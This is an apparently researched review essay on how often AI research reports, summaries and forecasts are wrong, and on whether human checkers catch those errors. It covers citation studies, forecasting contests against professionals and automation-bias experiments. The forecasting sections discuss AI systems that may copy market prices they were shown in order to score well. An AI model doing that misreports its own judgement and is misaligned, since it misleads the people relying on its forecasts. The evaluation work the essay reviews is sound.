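The choice between the four views depends partly on measurable facts. Requiring a named person to check each output does little good if that person misses most of the errors, so it matters how often AI-written summaries are wrong and how many errors people catch in the time they have. Relying on a system's record makes sense only if its forecasts are accurate on the kinds of question that matter to its users, and the case is stronger if people's changes tend to make those forecasts worse. Organised opposition has to find more real errors than the same hours of ordinary reading would. Putting the duty on institutions and suppliers prevents errors only if someone can hold them to it, so it matters who has answered for errors so far and whether they could have prevented them.

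## How often AI summaries and research reports are wrong

Only a small share of the references in AI-written reports are now invented. Much more often, the reports cite real sources that don't support their claims. Most published error rates come from software that judges other software's output, and this affects the results enough that knowing how each rate was measured is as important as knowing the rate.

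### Invented and dead links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems gave when answering questions from DeepResearch Bench, a public set of 100 research tasks in English and Chinese. A program tried to open each link and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It counted a dead link as a real page that had gone offline if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't.

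Across ten AI systems from 2024 or 2025, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links were dead, depending on the system, and between 3.0% and 13.3% appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which writes long reports after many searches, had the highest rate of apparently invented links and gave the most links, about 113 per question. OpenAI's deep research product gave 41 per question, and 3.5% of them appeared to be invented.

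Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links conservative, but their method can also overcount such links. A link to a real page counts as invented if the page has gone offline and the archive never copied it.

A second test used 2,177 expert-written questions in 32 fields. The share of links that were dead was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in health and medicine.

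Dead links are easy to fix, because software can test a link without understanding the report. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a link-checking tool and let them replace bad links before answering 435 of the questions. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked automated visitors or required payment. In a sample of 600 such links, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the totals. The tool helped GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, much less. In its answers, 7.5% of links were still dead, because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

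### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation's link can work even when the page doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations, then used a language model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right subject. The share of specific claims that the pages supported was lower, from 39% for GPT-5 mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

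Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below the version before it, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. But Claude Sonnet improved from 52% to 59% between versions 4.5 and 4.6.

More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two uses of its tools, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so the models were finding suitable sources but citing them for claims they didn't support. The proposed explanation, which the experiment didn't test directly, is that a model working from many pages mixes up their contents.

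The low scores probably overstate the problem. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the method applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation. Some of those sentences then fail because the source was meant only for the last one. A claim also fails if the judge is uncertain. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports, because success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% fit a sample of 30. The decline with more searching is harder to dismiss, because the same method scored both short and long searches.

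The original DeepResearch Bench evaluation found higher citation accuracies, from 78% to 94% as quoted by Rao and colleagues, but it assumed that the cited pages could be retrieved. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so the gap between the two sets of results may be due as much to the scoring as to the products tested.

A claim can also be true even though its citation does not support it, so *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked statements against the web, whether or not they had a citation. The study collected 900 reports from nine commercial products between August and November 2025. GPT-5 mini picked out the checkable statements, searched for evidence and labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown. The share it labelled right ranged from 59% for Perplexity to 82% for Manus.

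Most of the other statements were unknown. Only about 4% of Manus's statements and 15% of Perplexity's were wrong. An unknown statement may well be true, but a checker who has to sign the report may not be able to confirm it either.

Counting errors per report would give a different ranking. DeepSeek's reports averaged 1.8 wrong statements and Gemini's averaged 4.2. But Gemini's error rate was lower, about 5% compared with 7%, because its reports contained more than three times as many checkable statements.

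### Where the errors start

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traced errors back through three open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. In each system, a coordinating agent assembles the final report from material that other agents gather.

They started with a sentence in the final report that its citations did not support, and compared it with the material the coordinating agent had received. If that material did not support the sentence, or if the agent had lost or omitted the necessary citations, the coordinating agent had introduced the error. Otherwise, they repeated the test on the agent that had supplied the passage, and kept working backward until they found the source of the error or reached the original document.

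| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors that started with the coordinating agent | Errors that were unsupported content rather than citation faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The result for AI-Q is surprising because its coordinating agent was one of its more reliable parts. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 31% of the sentences they sampled from that agent, compared with 71% for the agents that wrote research notes. One reason for the result is that many of the notes never reached the report. Another is that the tracing method works backward from the report and stops at the first fault it finds. If both the notes and the final sentence were wrong, it attributes the error only to the coordinating agent, so the 84.7% does not show that the notes were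 sound.

About 70% of the coordinating agent's errors in AI-Q involved citations. The agent used notes that had no source, left sentences uncited, or cited only some of the necessary sources. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often invented a statistic and attributed it to a source.

The most reliable material in AI-Q was text copied from a single document, which had problems in 3.8% of cases. Summaries that combined several documents had mistakes in 62% of sentences. Hirsch and colleagues tried giving the coordinating agent the copied excerpts instead of the notes and, in a separate trial, adding one sentence telling it not to use information without citations. Over 50 tasks, each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so chance may explain part of the gain, but both changes take little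 effort to try.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to measure how often the summaries overstated findings. The study checked for changes such as turning "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients", or turning a finding into a recommendation.

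DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B wrote summaries with overly broad conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, even when instructed to be accurate. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high for the models. Because this compares odds rather than probabilities, if 10% of the human summaries had this fault, for example, about 35% of the models' summaries would.

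Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in this test. Companies have since replaced all ten models, so the rates are out of date.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of all the answers and 76% of Gemini's had at least one significant issue. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

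The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. According to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, 81% of answers had some problem, however small.

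The EBU and BBC report shows that the assistants had improved. In the BBC's own results, 37% of answers had a significant issue, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study published in February 2025.

Journalists are well qualified to judge these answers, but their employers have a stake in how AI companies use their work. The EBU was also pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism (EBU, 2025). It said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round appears to be public.

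### Missed studies and wrong numbers in systematic reviews

Systematic reviews allow a fairer comparison because people and software can screen the same studies and extract the same data. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared their system, otto-SR, with the usual procedure, in which two people assess each study.

| Task | otto-SR | Human procedure |
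|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies excluded | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

At these rates, if a search returned 5,000 studies and 100 were relevant, otto-SR would miss about 3 of the relevant studies and the human reviewers would miss about 18. Each would also keep roughly 100 irrelevant studies.

Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. In the typical review, it found two eligible studies that the original authors had probably missed. After the new analyses, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and another review lost one.

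These are strong results, but they come from a preprint by the system's developers, and the human reviewers did surprisingly badly. Two independent screeners should miss far fewer than 18% of relevant studies, even if each misses the 13% that Flemyng and colleagues cite. These reviewers may have been less skilled than average, or both may have tended to miss the same studies. Better reviewers would have narrowed the gap between the humans and the system.

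Performance also varies a lot between tools and between stages of a review. A team used Nested Knowledge, a commercial platform for systematic reviews, to repeat a finished review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer. The software's recall in screening titles and abstracts was 82% to 87%, measured against human decisions. It then identified only 17 of the 61 relevant studies from their full text. The platform had no feature for full-text screening at the time, so the team improvised one, and the result is weak evidence of how well tools built for that task perform.

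The software extracted 73% of the data correctly on average. About 13% was wrong, and most of the rest was missing or incomplete. About 25% of the cost data, which was the subject of the review, was wrong. One likely reason is that studies report costs inconsistently, so extracting them takes more interpretation than copying a patient's age. The error rate for patient characteristics was about 9%, so a team that tested the software only on those might have trusted the cost figures too much.

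### When AI agents do the research themselves

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built to handle.

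An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing. It read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a formatted paper. People had to fix one bug in the supporting software, but the agents did the engineering for the research themselves. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed researchers beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

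The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the two resulting papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The main faults were in the reasoning. On the question about tables, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that none would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". On the question about personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked data or hidden experiments, so both papers would have passed a check for fabrication.

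The agents also made poor use of good criticism. Each could send drafts to a reviewer, a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with better data or a different method.

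Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The grades measure whether a paper is good enough for a leading conference, a standard many human papers fail, so they aren't error rates. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same faults.

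Few outsiders can check such work as closely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research, most of them built on language models. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems. Only 38% of the systems came with the random settings or records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% had any reported method for checking that a result was new.

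### Why the rates cannot be pooled

An average of all these figures would be meaningless, because the studies count different things.

| Study | What it counts | When it counts as a failure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Links | The page does not open | Software |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claims paired with a cited page | The page does not clearly support the claim | Language model |
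| Wang and colleagues | Checkable statements, cited or not | Evidence from the web does not confirm the statement | Language model |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | The citations are missing or inadequate | Language model |
| EBU and BBC | Whole answers | The answer has at least one significant issue | Journalists |

Counting errors by whole answer instead of by claim can greatly increase the measured error rate. Suppose an answer makes 12 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so about 46% of answers would contain at least one error even though 95% of claims are right.

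A system can also score higher by attempting less. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, 51% of Pixtral Large's claims were supported, compared with 48% of GPT-5.4's. But Pixtral Large produced a usable report with citations for only 17% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 did so for all of them.

Automated judges add their own errors. Wang and colleagues' judge agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements. A person re-examined 20 of the disagreements with help from another language model and sided with the judge in 70% of them. The human labels were therefore imperfect too, although using a second model makes this check less independent. Hirsch and colleagues' judge matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences, on a harder task with six possible labels.

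Suppose a judge wrongly fails 20% of supported claims and wrongly passes 20% of unsupported ones. If a system really supports 95% of its claims, its measured score will be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77%. A system that supports 80% will score 68%. The judge makes both systems look worse than they are and shrinks the gap between them from 15 percentage points to 9. A system that supports only 10% of its claims will look better than it is, with a score of 26%.

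Real judges don't make the two kinds of mistake equally often, and they may favour writing that resembles their own. If a buyer's experts have already checked a sample of claims in a trial, the buyer could use their verdicts to measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and correct the automated score.

### Which errors are falling with newer models

The evidence of improvement is strongest for invented references. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its scholarly references and GPT-4 invented 18%, both without searching the web. The newer systems that search the web have lower rates, but those rates are for links, which are not quite the same as scholarly references.

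The total number of invented references can rise even if the rate per reference falls. Rao and colleagues also cite research that found more than ten times as many invented references in computational linguistics papers in 2025 as in 2024. More authors were probably using AI tools, and some did not check the results.

Successive models have not steadily improved at supporting individual claims, and nobody appears to have repeated the overgeneralisation test on 2026 models. The BBC's comparison is unusual because it measured the same kind of answer at two dates.

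The type of error may be changing too. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the coordinating agents ran on stronger models than the agents beneath them, and unsupported content made up a much smaller share of the coordinating agents' mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the stronger models explain this, but they did not test the same model in each role. If they are right, checkers will find fewer invented statistics as models improve, and a larger share of the errors will be true statements attached to the wrong source.

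## How accurate AI forecasts are, and what their records show

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes mainly from two public tests, one run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the other by the Forecasting Research Institute. There is much less evidence about events that are very rare, years away, or dependent on a decision nobody has made yet.

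### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus has held contests between AI systems and people since 2024. When Metaculus (2026) renamed the series FutureEval in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead, but it projected that AI systems could pass them by mid-2027. Metaculus chooses these forecasters, called Pros, for their past accuracy on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

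In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

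Metaculus then compared the Pros with a team of the ten bots that had scored best on questions the Pros did not answer. Selecting the bots this way meant that none could join the team through lucky guesses on the 99 questions that both groups answered. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The bot team's head-to-head score on a question is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% probability and the Pros give it 70%. The bots score −15.4 if the event happens. If it doesn't, they score +28.8, because they gave that outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 30%. An average of zero means that the teams were equally accurate over the whole set, although they may have disagreed on many questions. A negative average means that the Pros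 were more accurate.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
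| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | No |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval beside it is calculated from his reported p-value of 0.935.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team gave the eventual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, on average. By spring 2026 the gap was about 1%. The two teams' forecasts had also moved closer together on individual questions. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the standard deviation of the score across questions fell from about 42 points to about 18.

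Individual bots have been slower to catch up. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring, well below the bot team's −1.25.

### Why no significant difference does not mean equality

The spring result is compatible with a small lead for either side, and Metaculus warns that it "should not be confused with a tie". If the Pros' true lead was 4 points, a 99-question contest would often have failed to detect it.

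With a standard deviation of 18 points per question, a test of 99 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points. Detecting a gap of 1.25 points with the same reliability would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 contests of that size. So the Pros may be slightly better, but these contests would probably not detect it.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal. An organisation can get a more useful answer by deciding beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate. If it would accept a system up to 5 points worse than the Pros, the whole spring interval falls within that limit, but the summer interval extends beyond it, so the summer contest alone would not justify buying the system.

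The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots lost on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) and won on numeric questions (+3.47). There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so these differences may be due to chance.

### The parity claim on ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from platforms where people bet on or forecast events.

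The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, two from xAI had 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's had 0.14. Each p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a modest human lead either.

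Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI model had done before. The institute gives these questions particular weight because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions depend more on looking up figures and calculating base rates, which language models do well. In a preliminary ranking of dataset questions alone, 17 AI submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

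The institute attaches substantial caveats to these results. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, and the statistical method that compares them with today's systems becomes less reliable over time. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The rankings may also change as more questions resolve.

The statistical method is necessary because the superforecasters and the current AI systems answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post with published code, explains the adjustment for market questions. ForecastBench takes a forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the score that the market price would have earned on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where lower is better. Cassi's adjusted score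 is −0.0220.

That difference is well within the margin of error. The superforecasters' score comes from 57 resolved questions, and its confidence interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The overall ranking gives market and dataset questions equal weight, so half of the human result depends on those 57 questions.

Alur and colleagues made a similar claim earlier, reporting in 2025 that their AIA Forecaster had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. But the system did worse than the market price on a harder set of questions from actively traded prediction markets.

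The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 scores. No results from it appear to be public yet.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in people staying ahead of AI. Its *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the parity claim, makes several objections that other evidence can help test.

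Good Judgment objects that the AI systems on ForecastBench keep improving while the human scores date from July 2024. This is true, and human forecasters have probably improved too, since many now use AI for their research. But when Metaculus tested its Pros in spring 2026, they had only a small lead over the AI systems. Metaculus published that result in September, after Good Judgment had cited the Pros' record of leading every contest "by a large margin" to support its case. The Pros aren't the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters, so a new ForecastBench round would still be useful.

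The frozen baseline also causes a problem for anyone following the rankings, because the superforecasters' score can change even though their forecasts don't. ForecastBench converts its adjusted scores into an index from 0 to 100, and between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Dominus explains that the conversion depends on how hard the whole pool of market questions is, and the pool had become harder. Comparing an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would therefore give the wrong answer.

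Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, an earlier research programme, in which teams consistently beat individuals. These conditions may well have lowered the human score, but ForecastBench uses the median of 39 people's forecasts, which removes many individual errors. A reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite complaint, that it is unfair to compare one language model with the median of a crowd. FutureEval is a better test of Good Judgment's objection because its Pros could talk to each other, and the bots still came close.

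Good Judgment's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. It cites two market questions from the institute's post, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It argues that anyone could settle these from sports and climate databases, while its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data. A question that a database can settle may still be hard to forecast, but these examples are very different from asking whether a border dispute will become a war.

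Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Their outcomes were nearly settled, so a good forecaster had little room to stand out. This doesn't seem to have biased the comparison against the superforecasters, whose adjusted score moved by only 0.0006 when Dominus corrected for the difference in question mix. The objection therefore does little to undermine the parity claim on these questions, but it limits how far the claim extends to others.

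### Whether the systems copy market prices

On ForecastBench, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecast is due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Good forecasts should be similar to market prices because both track the same events, but 0.994 is so high that the model was probably copying the price or adjusting it slightly.

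GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence about the current leading systems. Dominus examined 423,396 resolved market forecasts up to August 2026 and found that forecasts still often closely matched the market price. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95. This doesn't prove that the systems copied the price, because outside developers don't publish what information their systems used.

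Giving models the price clearly improves their forecasts. The institute ran its own models on the same questions with and without it. In Dominus's analysis, their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher, at 70.9.

Cassi's system scored 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. Copying the market price they saw can't explain either score, because even submitting the newer price from the day the forecast was due would have scored only 72.3. People used the price too, and one superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

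It is less clear whether Cassi's system beats the market. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price they were given, and 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of several hundred entries will look good by chance. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because others had singled them out beforehand. But the institute had picked Cassi because it topped the ranking, so Cassi's p-value probably still overstates the evidence.

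A Financial Times test described by Good Judgment compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI system matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters beat the market. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but this is little evidence that the superforecasters were better. A 92% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, close to the perfect score of 0, whereas a 100% forecast would have got the worst possible score if the Fed had held rates. The Fed usually announces eight decisions a year, so the whole test covered fewer than 20.

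### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak linked to a ship would infect at least five people who hadn't been passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for about $2,000, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

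The Cup is weaker evidence of parity than FutureEval. Anyone can enter, so the people at the top aren't necessarily the best human forecasters. Entrants score highest by keeping their forecasts closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can update its forecasts day and night. With hundreds of entrants, the winner has usually been lucky as well as skilled. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing startups, compares such results to exhibition matches.

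Still, three places in the top five would be surprising if AI systems were much worse than good human forecasters. These results are also more convincing than stories about trading profits. One of the developers behind the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. But newspapers don't write about traders who lose small stakes, so nobody can tell from this case how much of the return was due to skill.

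### Leakage in tests on past events

FutureEval, ForecastBench and the Cup all use questions about events that haven't happened yet. Backtests, which use past events, are faster but can leak information from after the supposed forecast date. Daniel Paleka and colleagues warned in a 2025 paper on evaluating language-model forecasters that this leakage makes many reported results hard to trust.

A model tested on past events may have read about the outcome during training. It may also find the outcome while searching, since a news page dated 2024 can include a correction from 2025, and a search engine may rank old pages by what later turned out to be important. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If someone writing a test in 2026 asks whether a little-known minister would resign by March 2025, they probably chose the question because the minister resigned.

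Even a few leaked answers can noticeably improve a system's measured score. Suppose its true Brier score is 0.20, but it finds the answer to one question in ten and scores 0.01 on those. Its measured score will be 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.181. That improvement of 0.019 is about as large as the gaps between good systems, and it would disappear on live questions.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested how well models predict the size of effects reported in economics papers. The author then removed the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, because a model would do best on results it already had access to. On the remaining papers, every model still beat a simple benchmark, the average effect in the sample's other papers. A few leaked results are therefore unlikely to explain the models' success, although this check could miss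 a leak that helped slightly with every paper.

Backtests are still valuable for improving a system. A developer can remove all information from after a certain date, change the instructions and run the same questions again, which is impossible with people. But an organisation choosing a system should give much more weight to its score on live questions, even if there are fewer of them.

### Conditional, long-range and rare events

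Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) describes what remains untested in AI forecasting, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute. One gap is conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. When the institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The people he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and were preparing a new test.

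Policymakers usually want to know what their decision would cause, which is even harder to forecast. A party may be more likely to win because the economy is already bad, so a high chance of recession if it wins doesn't show that its victory would cause one. Researchers can't rerun an election to find out, so the institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Success in a game may not carry over to real policy, but the test would at least show whether a system can distinguish a decision's effects from outcomes that are only correlated with it.

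AI progress is another weak area. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of math prize problems. He counts that forecast as a failure. Some experts reply that forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together, so several years of misses may be one large error.

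People also forecast less accurately the further ahead an event is. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. No comparable result exists for current AI systems because they are too new. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better than AI for forecasts years ahead, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

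The human record on distant risks is also thin. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. The questions about catastrophes decades away are still open.

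When questions concern rare events, a single surprise can decide a contest. Suppose the Pros give an event a 2% chance, the bots give it 0.5%, and it happens. The bot team scores −139 on that question, which would lower its average over 99 questions by 1.4 points, more than the Pros' lead in spring. In a season without such an event, the bots' overconfidence would have almost no effect on their score.

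### Applying a record to a new question

Suppose a trade ministry uses an AI forecasting system in January to estimate the chance that a neighbouring country will raise its steel tariff by April, and the system puts it at 30%. The question resembles those in the public tests because it has a near deadline, a clear outcome and plenty of news coverage. If the system has done well on FutureEval, the ministry has good reason to take its forecast about as seriously as one from a panel of experts. The panel could cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while a forecast from the startup FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

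The ministry should still not treat 30% as exact. The spring results imply that the bot and Pro teams' forecasts commonly differed by about as much as 30% differs from 36%. If the ministry would prepare for a tariff only if its probability were above one in three, a difference that large could change its decision, so a second forecast from people or from a system built on another company's model could be worth the cost.

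The record must also belong to the system the ministry is using. FutureEval's headline score is for a team of the ten best bots, while a customer usually buys one. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08. A bot's settings also affect its score. In spring, Metaculus ran two bots with the same model (GPT-5.1) and the same instructions, but allowed one more reasoning. The bot with more reasoning averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots, and the one with less averaged 4.6. A supplier that quotes the first bot's record while selling the setting with less reasoning would be misleading its customers.

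If a prediction market covers the tariff, the ministry should find out whether the system used the market price. A forecast of 30% adds little support to a market price of 31% if the system started from that price. The ministry could ask the supplier to run the question again with market sites blocked. If the forecast then rises to 55%, the original answer came mostly from the market, and the system's own research supports a higher probability.

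A system's record may not cover a slightly different question. No system has a published record on causal forecasts, such as whether the ministry's own concession would prevent the tariff, or on long-range ones, such as whether the country will still make steel in 2045. On such questions the ministry would be relying on the system's reasoning, which its staff would have to check themselves.

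## Whether people catch the errors when they check

In recent experiments, people reviewing AI-written text missed between about a fifth and three-quarters of the planted errors. Expertise and having the right source material at hand both help, but people often don't look at the source unless checking is their only task.

### The flight simulator

The classic demonstration of automation bias is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives detailed results for an experiment of the same design.

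Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and displayed instructions. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

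The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). These are omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not report it. For another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), although the instruments in front of them showed something different. Only one student made none of these commission errors, and 23% made all six.

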